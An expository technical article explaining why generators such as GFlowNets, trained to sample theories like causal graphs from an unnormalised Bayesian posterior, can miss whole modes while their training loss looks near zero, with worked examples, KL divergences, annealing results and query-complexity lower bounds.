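# Missed modes when a generator is trained to sample theories from an unnormalised Bayesian posterior

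## Sampling theories when only relative probabilities can be computed

Bayesian inference divides belief among rival explanations of the same data. Each explanation starts with a probability, which rises or falls according to how well the explanation accounts for the data. The arithmetic is quick for a handful of explanations, but the causal diagrams, equations or computer programs that might account for a scientific dataset are usually far too numerous to list.

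Researchers therefore train a neural network, called a generator, to draw explanations at random, drawing better supported ones more often. A perfect generator would produce every explanation exactly in proportion to its probability. Real ones can leave out a whole family of good explanations while reproducing the rest faithfully, and the figures that engineers watch during training may not show the omission. The problem arises because a computer can work out how probable any explanation is relative to another, but not the probability of either.

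### Theories, scores and the normalising constant

A theory here means any candidate explanation precise enough to assign the data a probability. The standard example is a causal graph, a diagram with one dot per variable and arrows for direct influence, in which no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Two numbers settle a theory's standing. The prior is its probability before anyone looks at the data, and it usually favours simplicity: Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, let it fall exponentially with the number of bits it takes to write the theory down. The likelihood is the probability that the theory assigns to the data actually observed. The product of the two is the theory's score, and Bayes' rule turns scores into probabilities:

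posterior probability of a theory = (prior × likelihood) / Z

The normalising constant Z is the sum of the scores of all theories. Dividing each score by Z gives probabilities that add up to 1, and these probabilities are the posterior over theories.

A problem might have two good theories. Theory A has a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.04, so its score is 0.004. Theory B is simpler but fits the data less well, with a prior of 0.2 and a likelihood of 0.02, so its score is also 0.004. The scores of all other theories sum to 0.002. Z is then 0.01, and the posterior probability is 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for all other theories combined.

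Comparing theories A and B doesn't require Z, because it appears in both probabilities and cancels from their ratio. Each theory can also be scored without considering any others. For some families of causal graph, such as linear models with Gaussian noise, the likelihood has an exact formula (Deleu, 2025, *Generative Flow Networks*). Scoring a theory takes much less compute than calculating Z, but it can still take a lot. If a theory describes only some aspects of the world, its likelihood is itself a large sum over the possible values of the quantities it leaves unstated. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate that sum with another neural network.

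Computing the normalising constant Z requires scoring every possible theory. Deleu puts the number of possible causal graphs at about 10^18 for 10 variables and about 10^72 for 20. A computer that scored a billion graphs a second would need about thirty years to score every graph for 10 variables and around 10^55 years for 20.

Ties like the one between A and B are common in causal questions. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) points out that passive observations of two correlated variables generally cannot show which one causes the other, however many are collected. Deleu illustrates this with a barometer. A table of past readings fits "the weather moves the needle" as well as "the needle moves the weather". To tell the two theories apart, someone has to move the needle by hand and see whether the weather changes. Until then, an accurate posterior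 keeps both theories, even though they make opposite predictions about that test.

A mode is a region of high probability surrounded by regions of low probability, and the two barometer theories are a small example. Getting from one to the other by adding and removing arrows means passing through the graph with no arrow. That graph treats the needle and the weather as unrelated, so a strong correlation between them in the data makes its score tiny.

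### Training without examples

Most generative models learn from examples. An image generator trains on existing images to produce more like them. If we could train the network on a thousand theories drawn from the posterior in the example, about four hundred of them would be B. The training data would include B in the right proportion from the start, whether or not anyone had thought to look for it.

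No collection of samples exists for a posterior over theories, since drawing them is the problem to be solved. Training can use only the scoring function. *Flow Sampling* (Havens, Karrer and Shaul, 2026) describes the same situation in physics and chemistry, where a known energy function defines the target distribution and no samples from it are available. In continuous problems like these, evaluating the function can also give its gradient, which the learner can use to move towards higher-scoring candidates. Causal graphs and programs are discrete, so evaluating one gives only its own score and no information about similar candidates.

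Bengio and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing theories to positions on a map, where altitude represents probability and the modes are mountains. Training the generator is like asking a visually impaired person to find all the mountains in the world using only an altimeter, which gives the height of the current position relative to positions already measured. The person may find mountains by luck, or by inferring their likely locations from known ones, but can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every position. Relative heights also don't show what share of the total volume of the world's mountains a particular mountain makes up. That share corresponds to posterior probability, and computing it requires Z.

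The comparison with a map is imperfect because the distance between two theories, unlike the distance between two places, depends on the moves available for changing one into the other. If the barometer example allowed a move that reverses an arrow, its two theories would be one move apart.

### Markov chains and the valleys between modes

The classical way to sample from scores alone is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). Its best-known version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, holds one theory at a time and repeatedly proposes a small random change to it, such as adding or removing an arrow. At each step, it divides the new theory's score by the current theory's score. If the new theory scores at least as well, the algorithm moves to it. If the new theory scores lower, the algorithm moves with a probability equal to the ratio and otherwise stays where it is. (The ratio needs a correction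 when the proposal rule favours one direction over the other.) The algorithm uses only ratios, so it never needs Z. In a long enough run, the chain spends time at each theory in proportion to its posterior probability.

How long the chain must run depends on the scores of the theories between A and B. Suppose every route from A to B passes through theories that score 4 × 10^-8, a hundred-thousandth of A's score. A chain at A will accept a step to one of these theories about once in 100,000 attempts. It is then at least as likely to step back as to go on, and each additional low-scoring theory on the route makes a crossing less likely. Meanwhile, the chain keeps recording A and its close relatives, so its output looks reasonable even though B is missing.

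According to Jain and colleagues, the time an MCMC chain takes to move from one mode to another can grow exponentially in high-dimensional problems whose modes are small and far apart. This is the mode-mixing problem. They add that improved versions of MCMC work only for certain classes of distribution, which do not include distributions over complex objects such as graphs. MCMC's convergence guarantee still holds in these cases, because it concerns the limit of an infinitely long run. Havens and colleagues note that chains also produce their samples one after another, which makes them a poor fit for work that needs fast samplers for many different targets.

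### Building a theory step by step

An amortised sampler does the search in advance, during the long training of a neural network. The trained network then produces each sample in one short pass, independently of the last. Because it builds every theory from scratch, it does not have to move from A to B through the low-probability region between them.

The generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is the type of amortised sampler that researchers have applied most directly to posteriors over theories. It builds an object in small steps. For a causal graph, it starts with the variables and no arrows. At each step, the network assigns a probability to stopping and to adding each arrow that would not close a loop, then randomly selects one of these options according to those probabilities. If it selects stopping, the graph is complete and the computer calculates its score, which GFlowNet papers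 call the reward.

One complication is that many paths lead to the same graph. Two arrows can go in in two orders, ten arrows in 3,628,800. The probability that the generator produces a given graph is the sum over all these paths, which is soon too long to compute. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, get round the sum with a condition that concerns a single path:

Z × P_F(path) = score(theory) × P_B(path | theory)

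P_F(path) is the probability that the generator takes exactly this path, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The other side of the equation is the score of the finished theory multiplied by P_B, a factor that divides the score among the paths leading to that theory. P_B is the product of the probabilities of each removal when the finished theory is taken apart one piece at a time. These products add up to 1 over all the paths to one theory. Z is a single adjustable number that training fits along with the network.

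Suppose theory A is a graph with two arrows, and P_B assigns probability 0.5 to each of its two paths. The right-hand side is then 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002 for each path. With Z at its true value of 0.01, the equation holds if the generator takes each path with probability 0.2. It then produces A with probability 0.4, which equals A's posterior probability of 0.004 / 0.01. In general, summing the equation over all paths to one theory eliminates P_B and leaves Z times the theory's probability equal to its score. Summing over all theories then shows that Z must equal the sum of all scores. A generator that satisfies the condition on every path therefore samples from the exact posterior, without anyone having to list the theories.

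Training turns the condition into a loss, a number that measures error:

loss(path) = [log( Z × P_F(path) / (score × P_B(path | theory)) )]²

The loss is zero when the two sides agree. The computer draws a path, calculates the loss, adjusts the network and Z slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Whitammer and colleagues prove that the network samples correctly if the loss is zero on every complete path. When training uses random paths, their guarantee requires that the distribution they are drawn from gives every path some chance of appearing, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Jain and colleagues listed designing an efficient distribution this broad as an open problem in 2023.

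The original GFlowNet paper, *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), had already required that training be "sufficiently exploratory". *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) says more bluntly that GFlowNets replace the intractability of MCMC with the challenge of training, which would be just as intractable if the modes had no pattern from which a learner could guess at new ones.

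### A generator that never produces B

Suppose now that no training path ever ends in B. The scores of the theories that training does reach add up to 0.004 + 0.002 = 0.006, and Z converges to that value. The generator gives A a probability of 0.004 / 0.006, or 0.67. The remaining theories share 0.33, of which B gets almost none. On each of A's two paths, the left-hand side of the trajectory balance equation is 0.006 × 1/3 = 0.002 and the right-hand side is 0.002 as before, so the equation balances there, as it does on every other path used in training.

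A sampler can estimate Z from its own output by dividing each sample's score by the probability of generating that sample, then averaging the results. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, proves that if a sampler is confined to one part of the target, the expected estimate is Z times the share of the target's probability in that part. Here that is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. Drawing more samples would not bring the estimate closer to Z, because 0.006 is the correct normalising constant when B is excluded.

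Xu also gives a measure of this failure, the missing mass, which is the sum over all modes of the amount by which the generator's probability falls short of the target's. Modes that receive too much probability count as zero. In the example the missing mass is 0.4, all of it from B. If the generator produced B once in a hundred samples, the missing mass would still be 0.39, so seeing a mode in the samples does not show that the generator covers it. A missed mode is therefore one to which the generator gives far less probability than the target does, even if that probability is not zero.

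### Reverse and forward KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of mismatch between two distributions, and its value can change if they are swapped. Here, p is the posterior probability of a theory, and q is the probability that the generator produces that theory.

reverse KL = sum over theories of q × log(q / p)

forward KL = sum over theories of p × log(p / q)

The reverse and forward KL divergences are each zero only when the generator matches the posterior exactly. The reverse KL weights each theory by how often the generator produces it, so a theory that it almost never produces contributes almost nothing. The forward KL weights each theory by its true posterior probability, so a good theory to which the generator assigns a tiny probability q increases the divergence greatly.

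If the generator in the example produces B once in a million samples, the reverse KL is 0.51 and the forward KL is 4.85, using natural logarithms. As the generator's probability of producing B falls further towards zero, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL stays at about 0.51.

The forward KL would be better at detecting missed modes, but it is an average over samples from the posterior, which nobody has. One can instead sample from another distribution and weight each sample by its posterior probability divided by its probability under that distribution. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) warns that such weights can add variance, and that they add more the further apart the two distributions are. In the example, B would carry a weight of 400,000 when it appeared, but a batch of a thousand samples has only about one chance in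 a thousand of containing it.

Most methods minimise the reverse KL because it needs only the generator's own samples and their scores. Using scores in place of true probabilities gives the reverse KL minus log Z, an unknown constant. This quantity is 5.12 for the generator without B and 4.61 for a perfect generator. Someone who does not know Z cannot tell that a value lower than 5.12 is possible. Jain and colleagues report that methods based on the reverse KL tend to drop most modes of the posterior, or even settle on a single one.

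The different loss used by GFlowNets does not remove this problem. Whitammer and colleagues prove that when training is on-policy, meaning that the paths come from the current generator, trajectory balance changes the generator, on average, in the same direction as minimising the reverse KL between distributions over paths. The two methods differ in off-policy training, where paths come from any other source, such as a more random version of the generator or already known theories. Trajectory balance can use these paths without the troublesome importance weights. In *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, Bengio presents this as the convenient way to supply the exploration a GFlowNet needs to discover modes. The generator can be trained on B once B has been found, but finding B still requires search.

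### Exploration and exploitation

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways a generator can fall short, using terms from reinforcement learning. Unsuccessful exploration means the generator misses a mode altogether. Unsuccessful exploitation means it finds a mode but captures its shape poorly, because training took too few samples nearby. The generator may then produce theories that are nearly right but whose parts do not quite fit together.

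Suppose that A's share of 0.4 is split between two similar graphs, with 0.3 for the main graph and 0.1 for a variant with one extra arrow. A generator that gives them 0.38 and 0.02 has an exploitation problem. The variant turns up in its samples, the loss on paths to the variant is large, and further training on those paths will correct the proportions. Bengio and colleagues think this failure may be easier to handle than an exploration failure, since machine learning already has techniques for estimating a trained predictor's errors, and more computation shrinks those errors. Their partial remedy for exploration failures is to have the system score every theory that human scientists have already proposed. That would include B if somebody had published it, but the search would still have to find any theory that nobody has thought of.

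## Why training gives almost no signal about an unvisited mode

Training corrects the generator only on the paths it samples, so a theory it never samples has no effect on training, however high its score. The loss can therefore reach its minimum while a large share of the posterior is missing. If the generator still samples a mode, but very rarely, the training signal towards that mode is almost as small as the probability the generator still gives it.

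### A generator that is exact on part of the posterior

Let S be the set of theories that the generator produces, and let m be the share of posterior probability that S contains. In the earlier example S contains every theory except B, so m is 0.6. Suppose the generator gets the proportions within S exactly right. It then produces each theory in S with its posterior probability divided by m, and training fits a normalising constant of m × Z. On any path to a theory in S, the two factors of m cancel:

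(m × Z) × (P*(path) / m) = Z × P*(path) = score(theory) × P_B(path | theory)

Here P*(path) is the probability that a perfect generator would take the path. The loss is zero on every path the incomplete generator can draw, as it would be for a perfect generator.

The gradient used to update the network is zero too. The loss is the square of a log-ratio, so its gradient is twice the log-ratio times the log-ratio's own gradient, and the log-ratio is zero. This holds for every sample, so the updates also lack the random noise that might move the generator away from this solution.

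*Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) proves a result in the other direction. If a generator's average loss over its own paths is zero, the score it implies for each theory equals the true score inside S and zero everywhere else. This implied score is the generator's fitted constant times P_F divided by P_B. The proof assumes that, for each theory in S, P_F and P_B give positive probability to the same paths. The paper's method uses this result to train a second generator on the part of the score that the first one left out.

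Every theory in S has q / p = 1 / m, so the reverse KL, which is the average of log(q / p) over the generator's samples, is −log m. With m = 0.6 this gives the 0.51 found earlier. The constant ratio also makes the importance weights constant, and Xu shows that the effective sample size, a common diagnostic computed from them, then looks almost perfect.

### The gradient towards a rare mode

In practice a neural network rarely gives any theory a probability of exactly zero. Its last layer is usually a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive probabilities. So suppose B keeps a small probability w, and the other theories share the remaining 1 − w in the right proportions. Training does not adjust w directly. It adjusts a number η, from which w = sigmoid(η) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)). The reverse KL and its gradient are then:

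reverse KL = w log(w / 0.4) + (1 − w) log((1 − w) / 0.6)

gradient in η = w (1 − w) [logit(w) − logit(0.4)], where logit(w) = log(w / (1 − w))

The bracket measures how wrong w is. It grows only logarithmically as B becomes rarer, while the factor w in front shrinks in direct proportion to B's probability, so their product shrinks. The table shows this as B's share of the samples falls from a tenth to a millionth. Its last two columns give the trajectory balance loss with the constant Z at its best fit.

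| Probability of B (w) | Gradient in η | Appearances of B in 1,000 samples | Loss on a path to B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.16 | 100 | 2.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | −0.041 | 10 | 17 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | −0.0065 | 1 | 42 | 0.042 |
| 0.000001 | −0.000013 | 0.001 | 180 | 0.00018 |

The minus sign means that gradient descent always moves w in the right direction, which is up, but the gradient is very weak when w is small. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, raising w to 0.3 takes about 90 steps from 0.1 and about 800,000 steps from one in a million.

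In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of samples. At w = 0.000001, about 999 in every 1,000 batches of 1,000 samples contain no sample of B and so give essentially no information about it. When B does turn up, the loss on its path is very large, but B is so rare that the average loss engineers watch is only 0.00018.

The average loss peaks when w is about 0.06, so it can fall either because the generator is learning B properly or because it has almost stopped producing B. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) separates these two routes mathematically by splitting the full gradient of the average loss into two parts. One part corrects errors on the sampled paths, and the other moves sampling away from paths with large errors. In the paper's two-path example, training that follows the full gradient never reaches the correct distribution.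 Standard training drops the second part by treating the sampling distribution as fixed during each update. This keeps it from steering sampling away from B, but a falling loss curve still looks much the same whether the generator is learning B or losing it.

The imbalance can also reinforce itself. Dall'Antonia and colleagues (2025) split the average loss into a part from easy-to-reach modes and a part from hard-to-reach ones, each multiplied by how often training visits those modes. Training usually fits the easy modes first. The remaining loss is the error on the hard modes multiplied by their visit rate, and on-policy training keeps that rate low because the generator now concentrates on the modes it has already fitted.

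### The reachable set

Since a softmax gives every theory some probability, the useful question is whether the generator produces B often enough to matter. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) defines the reachable set as all objects that the generator builds with probability at least ε in at most T steps. The threshold ε depends on the sampling budget. For a million samples, a sensible ε would be around one in a million.

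A generator that produces an object with probability ε needs 1/ε samples on average to reach it. The object's probability along one path is the product of the step probabilities, so the expected number of samples grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps. Suppose the generator must take six steps with probability 0.1 each to build B, and the remaining steps are nearly certain. B then appears about once in a million samples, even though no single step is especially improbable. With two more such steps, it appears about once in a hundred million.

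Larger batches do little to help find B. With batches ten times the size, finding it takes a tenth as many batches but the same total number of samples, all drawn from the same generator with the same biases. Younis and colleagues therefore train several generators, each covering a different part of the space.

The reachable set also changes during training, because each update changes the probabilities of the steps. It can grow when the generator learns to make a useful step more often, or shrink if the generator finds a good theory close to the start and learns to stop early.

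### A chain of one hundred states

In *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025) built about the simplest problem in which this happens. It is a chain of 100 states, and at each state the generator either stops or moves to the next. Stopping at the first or last state scores 101, and stopping at any of the 98 between them scores 1. The scores add up to 300, so a correct generator stops at the first state with probability 101/300, or about 0.34, and at the last state with the same probability.

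An untrained generator that stops or advances with equal probability reaches the last state about once in 10^30 attempts. Training then makes it harder to get past the early states, because the generator soon reaches the high-scoring first state and learns to stop there. In the experiment, it first reached the far end only after about 190,000 paths and had still not converged after 200,000. Standard ways of adding randomness were not enough to solve this problem.

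The subset argument suggests why the generator found the far end. The first 99 states have a total score of 199, so a generator that is exact on them stops at the first state with probability 101/199, or 0.51, and reaches the 99th about once in 199 paths. From there the far end is one step away. Learning the middle states one after another therefore gives the generator a route to the end, even though each state in this experiment has a separate adjustable number and nothing learned at one state carries over to the next.

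That route depends on the scores in the middle. If they were 0.001 instead of 1, a generator exact on the first 99 states would reach the 99th only about once in 100,000 paths. Low-scoring regions are still a problem even though building each theory from scratch avoids the slow back-and-forth of a Markov chain. When every known theory beyond a certain step scores badly, the generator learns to avoid that step, and so also avoids any good theory beyond it.

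As a remedy, Malek and colleagues train a second generator whose score is the original score plus a multiple of the first generator's loss. The second generator therefore favours paths on which the first has a high loss, and the first trains on a mixture of these paths and its own. Bengio and colleagues had briefly suggested a second generator of this kind in *GFlowNet Foundations*. It still has to draw a path before the loss on that path can be computed, so it is most useful when errors on visited paths point towards the missing ones.

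### Collapse in a mixture of two clouds

The discrete examples leave open whether the generator misses modes because it lacks a gradient of the score or because its network is too simple to represent several modes. Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, rule out both explanations in a continuous problem. Their target is a mixture of two Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions) centred on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance R. The model is also a mixture of two Gaussians, so it can match the target perfectly. It is trained by following the gradient of the reverse KL, but it can still end up covering only one of the target's two Gaussians.

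They find two causes. In the first, *mean alignment*, both of the model's clouds move to the same target cloud. To isolate this cause, they fix the two clouds' weights at the correct values and train only their positions. The reverse KL contains a force that pushes the model's clouds apart, but this force decays exponentially as the separation R grows. Each cloud then moves towards whichever target cloud attracts it from its starting point, regardless of where the other cloud goes. Above a critical separation R_c, alignment becomes a stable equilibrium of the training dynamics. Whether a run ends there depends on its random start, so in moderate dimensions restarting with another random seed can be enough to avoid it.

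In *vanishing weight*, the model also trains the weights of its clouds. Both clouds drift towards the same target cloud, and once one of them fits it, the other's weight starts to fall. The force that moves a cloud is proportional to its weight, so the lighter cloud almost stops moving before it can reach the empty mode. If R is small, the weight eventually recovers. Closer to R_c, the model can look collapsed for a long time before the weight recovers, and this delay is estimated to grow as e^(R²). Above R_c, the collapse is permanent.

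This case is harder than that of theory B, where the generator already had B's internal proportions right and only its total probability was too small. Every gradient step there raised w, whereas in the mixture training first lowers the lighter cloud's weight because the cloud is in the wrong place. A generator that has not yet learned to build good theories of a new kind is in a similar position, since most of its early attempts will score badly.

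Soletskyi and colleagues found the same pattern in normalizing flows, neural networks that transform a simple distribution into a complicated one. In two dimensions, their flow captured both target modes at R = 2.5 but collapsed onto one at R = 3.1. The separation at which collapse began fell as the number of dimensions rose. The flow could represent both modes in either case, so training caused the failure, not a lack of capacity.

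### When annealing prevents collapse

A common remedy is *annealing*. Training starts with the score raised to a power β below 1, which flattens the target, and then gradually increases β to 1, which restores the target's true shape. By analogy with physics, 1/β is the temperature. In the earlier example, theories in the valley between A and B scored a hundred-thousandth as much as A. With β = 0.2 they would score a tenth as much. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) describes annealing as a natural strategy against mode collapse, because the model can find the modes gradually.

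*Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié, 2026) works out when annealing succeeds for the two-cloud target. Training adjusts the positions and widths of the model's clouds but not their weights. In a test with 512 dimensions, R = 3 and target weights of 0.8 and 0.2, ordinary training collapsed onto the heavier cloud. So did training that began with clouds wide enough to cover both modes, even when the clouds were kept at that width throughout. Training that began at a temperature of 10R² and cooled slowly found both modes.

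The difference lies in what the hot phase does to the centres of the clouds. Above a temperature of roughly R², the force that pushes the model's two clouds apart dominates, and they move to opposite sides of the origin. Below it, each cloud falls towards the mode on whose side it happens to be. Cooling therefore has to be slow enough for the clouds to separate before this happens. The probability of collapse is:

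collapse probability = erf( b × √d × e^(−I) )

Here d is the number of dimensions, and b measures how far the heavier mode's pull extends past the midpoint (0.077 in this test). I measures how much separation the hot phase produces, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. Without a hot phase, I is zero and the formula gives a collapse probability of 99% for this test. The successful schedule reduces that probability to about 17%, and doubling the cooling time reduces it to about 1%.

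Raising the starting temperature does not always help. If it is a hundred times higher but the cooling time stays the same, the formula gives about 40%, because the separating motion is slow at very high temperatures and the system then cools too fast. R is usually unknown, so Fogliani and colleagues recommend lengthening the cooling time whenever one raises the starting temperature. They found the same trade-off when they trained normalizing flows on targets with two and five clouds.

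All of these targets were mixtures of Gaussians, and posteriors over theories add a difficulty. Nearly all of the 10^72 or so causal graphs on 20 variables explain the data badly. Flattening the scores makes the valleys between modes shallower, but it also gives these poor graphs more of the total probability. A generator using the flattened scores could sample poor graphs for a very long time without coming near B.

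### Why the guarantee needs full support

Whitammer and colleagues prove that a generator with zero loss on every path is a correct sampler. The incomplete generator is consistent with this theorem because its loss is not zero on paths to B. Training minimises only the average loss over the paths it draws, and that average can be zero however large the loss is on paths it never draws. The guarantee therefore requires full support, meaning that every path has some chance of being drawn in training.

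A generator trained only on known good theories may also give too much probability to theories outside that list. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio and colleagues imagine training only on a dataset of objects that all have a score of 1. The generator could fit them by choosing its paths uniformly, but it would then also produce many bad objects that are not in the dataset. A list of known good theories is useful in training, but it cannot replace sampling from the rest of the space.

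Any softmax generator meets the condition on paper. Bengio and colleagues point out that it may still lack "effective support", because only some of the paths can come up in a finite time. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, turn this into a measurable requirement. For trajectory balance, their bound is:

reverse KL + forward KL ≤ c × √(coverage ratio × average loss)

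The number c is the total difference between the generator's path probabilities and the target's, and is at most 2. The coverage ratio is the largest value, across all paths, of a path's share of that difference divided by its share of the training samples.

For the generator that produces B once in a million samples, c is 0.8 and half of the total difference lies on paths to B. On-policy training visits those paths a millionth of the time, so the coverage ratio is 500,000. With the average loss of 0.00018 from the table, the bound is about 7.6, and the true value of the left-hand side is 5.4. So the loss can be tiny even when the match is very poor. If training never visits B, the coverage ratio is infinite and the bound puts no limit on the left-hand side.

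### What off-policy training changes

Off-policy training can improve the coverage ratio. If a tenth of the training paths led to B, this generator's average loss would jump from 0.00018 to about 16, and the network would start correcting the error at once. Fawkes and Hartford (2026) prove in *f-Trajectory Balance* that a squared log-ratio loss of this kind still has the correct distribution as its minimum when trained off-policy, as long as the training samples cover everything to which the target gives probability.

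They also construct losses that, on-policy, follow measures of mismatch other than the reverse KL, including the forward KL. In the example with B at one in a million, the average gradient of the forward KL in η is about −0.4, compared with −0.000013 for the reverse KL. Nearly all of this signal comes from the one sample in a million that is B, on which the loss is about 400,000. The other samples still give no information about where B is. Such a loss can help the generator keep modes that it visits occasionally, but it helps much less with a mode that it has never visited.

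Off-policy training therefore still depends on some way of finding B. Drawing theories uniformly at random would satisfy the full-support condition, but Dall'Antonia and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that this is often infeasible, because the space is exponentially large and many of its objects may be invalid. Replacing some of the generator's steps with random ones is easier. A causal graph on 10 variables has about 90 possible first arrows. If one step in a hundred is random, random choice gives any particular arrow a probability of about 0.0001. A theory that needs three specific arrows in a row, none of which the generator would add by itself, then comes up about once in a trillion attempts.

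## What a finite search can and cannot guarantee

Finding B requires a search, and any search scores only a finite number of theories. What the search establishes depends on its goal and on what the searcher already knew about the theories left unscored.

### Three goals for a search

The most demanding goal is to find every mode. A weaker one is to find theories that together hold nearly all of the posterior probability, say 99%. Another is to find only the theory with the highest score.

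A search can reach one of these goals without reaching the others. If the best theory has probability 0.1 and nine million others share the remaining 0.9 equally, a search that finds only the best theory captures a tenth of the probability. If the best theory instead has probability 0.999, finding it captures nearly all the probability, even if the search misses thousands of small modes.

Xu saw both situations in a cluster of 13 mutually attracting atoms, which has about 1,500 stable arrangements. Five independent searches, each from 6,000 random starting positions, all found the lowest-energy arrangement, but none found more than 446 arrangements. Missing the rest did not matter at low temperature, because the lowest-energy arrangement held practically all the probability. At high temperature, much of the probability moved to arrangements that were hard to find. A search from only 500 starts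 captured about 3% of the probability that the longer searches had located at that temperature.

*Improving the Evaluation of Samplers on Multi-Modal Targets* (Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié, 2025) distinguishes finding the modes from estimating how much probability each one holds. Finding every mode is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. Estimating the probabilities remains hard in high dimensions even when the modes' locations are known.

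### One peak among N candidates

Take N theories that all have the same low score, except for one peak that could equally well be anywhere. A search that scores m different theories misses the peak with probability

1 − m/N

No strategy finds a lone peak in fewer queries, on average, than random search without repeats. Until the search hits the peak, every score is the same low value, so the search has no basis for choosing where to look next. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) puts this average at (N + 1)/2 queries for N candidates. Among the 10^18 causal graphs on 10 variables, a billion queries miss the peak with probability 0.999999999.

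Having several peaks makes it easier to find one, but not to find most of them. If k equally high peaks are scattered at random among N graphs, finding the first takes (N + 1)/(k + 1) queries on average, according to *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016). With a million peaks among 10^18 graphs, that is about 10^12 queries. Finding 99% of the peaks would still require querying about 99% of the graphs, because a search that has covered some fraction of the graphs has found, on average, the same fraction of the peaks.

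A single peak that holds half the posterior probability must have a score equal to that of all the other graphs combined, or about 10^18 times their average. Modest differences can produce a ratio this large because likelihoods multiply across observations. If a theory makes each of 100 independent observations 1.5 times as probable as its rivals do, its likelihood is about 4 × 10^17 times theirs. With 1,000 observations, a factor of about 1.04 per observation is enough.

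The less realistic assumption is that all the other graphs score the same. A graph with half the right arrows often scores better than a graph with none, and a learner can use patterns like this to avoid visiting most of the space. But assuming that the scoring function is simple does not rule out a hidden peak. *Free Lunch* points out that a function with one peak is simple, because the position of the peak describes it almost completely. Specifying that position among 10^18 graphs takes about 60 bits, whereas an arbitrary table of scores takes at least 10^18 bits.

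A search can also start from a random theory and move repeatedly to a better-scoring neighbour until there is none, so it finds a peak whenever it starts on a slope that leads there. Xu notes that if a random start reaches the peak with probability α, then R independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − α)^R. For α = 0.001 and R = 1,000, this is 37%. The chance of finding a mode depends on the width of the slopes around it, which may have little to do with how much probability the mode holds.

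### A large mode that leaves no trace at the queried points

A continuous space has infinitely many candidates, but with each query a search can measure the slope and curvature of the score as well as its value. Xu proves that a finite number of these measurements, each of finite precision, still cannot certify a generator. For any algorithm that uses them to estimate the generator's missing mass, there are two targets that produce the same readings, although the missing mass is zero on one and arbitrarily close to 1 on the other.

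The proof first runs the algorithm on a target that the generator covers perfectly and records every point the algorithm queries. It then adds a bell-shaped bump, one unit wide, far from all of those points and large enough to hold, say, 99% of the new target's total score. The bump falls off so quickly that it changes the value, slope and curvature at every queried point by less than the measurement precision. The algorithm therefore makes the same queries on the new target and returns the same estimate. The true missing mass is 0 on the first target and 0.99 on the second, so the estimate is wrong by at least 0.495 on one of them.

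Any finite number of queries leaves room for the bump. If the bump must be at least a distance r from each of N queried points in d dimensions, it fits inside any ball with a radius greater than r × N^(1/d). For example, if the original target has a total score of 1 and the algorithm reads values to 16 decimal places, r is about 11.4 in 10 dimensions. After a billion queries, the bump still fits inside a ball with a radius of about 90.

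The bump can be changed slightly so that it falls smoothly to exactly zero before reaching any queried point. The scores at those points are then identical with or without the bump, at any precision. This matters because real programs work with the logarithm of the score, which can register much smaller changes where the score is tiny.

Under this result, a search can still show that mass is missing by finding a single high-scoring theory that the generator almost never produces. If the search finds no such theory, we learn nothing about the regions it did not query. Xu's own detection method can likewise give evidence of missing mass but cannot certify that none is missing.

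### The cost of covering a smooth landscape

Xu's bump has a fixed width, but it can be as far away as necessary. A finite search can cover the space if the searcher knows that the probability does not lie too far out and the modes are not too narrow. He and Zhang (2025), in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions*, calculate how many queries this takes.

They make two assumptions about the target. The gradient of its log-density changes by at most L per unit of distance, which rules out sharp spikes. The average squared distance from the origin is at most M, which keeps most of the probability within reach. The algorithm can ask for the value and gradient of the log-score at any point. Its samples must come from a distribution within total variation distance ε of the target, meaning that the two distributions never disagree by more than ε about the probability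 of any event. He and Zhang prove that, in five or more dimensions and for ε below 1/32, some targets require at least

(LM / (dε))^(c × d) queries

where c is a positive constant and LM is at least d.

The proof is a version of the hidden-peak argument. It starts with a Gaussian target, flattens a ring around the centre into a low plateau, and packs the ring with n non-overlapping balls. Each ball defines a new target, in which the density rises smoothly inside that ball until the ball holds about 9ε more probability, and stays the same everywhere else.

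If an algorithm makes fewer than εn/4 queries on the original target, at least two balls must each have less than an ε/3 chance of containing a query. Suppose one of these two balls contains the extra probability. The algorithm's queries will usually return the same values whichever ball it is, so its output will usually be the same. The two possible targets differ by more than 4ε, so that output cannot be within ε of both.

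The exponent d comes from the number of balls that fit in the ring. The smoothness limit L sets the smallest possible ball, and M limits how far out the ring can be. Earlier proofs put the bumps on the tail of a Gaussian, where the density is so low that a bump must rise a long way to hold enough probability. It must then be wide to stay within the smoothness limit, so fewer bumps fit. By raising the base density to a plateau, He and Zhang can use smaller balls and obtain a stronger bound.

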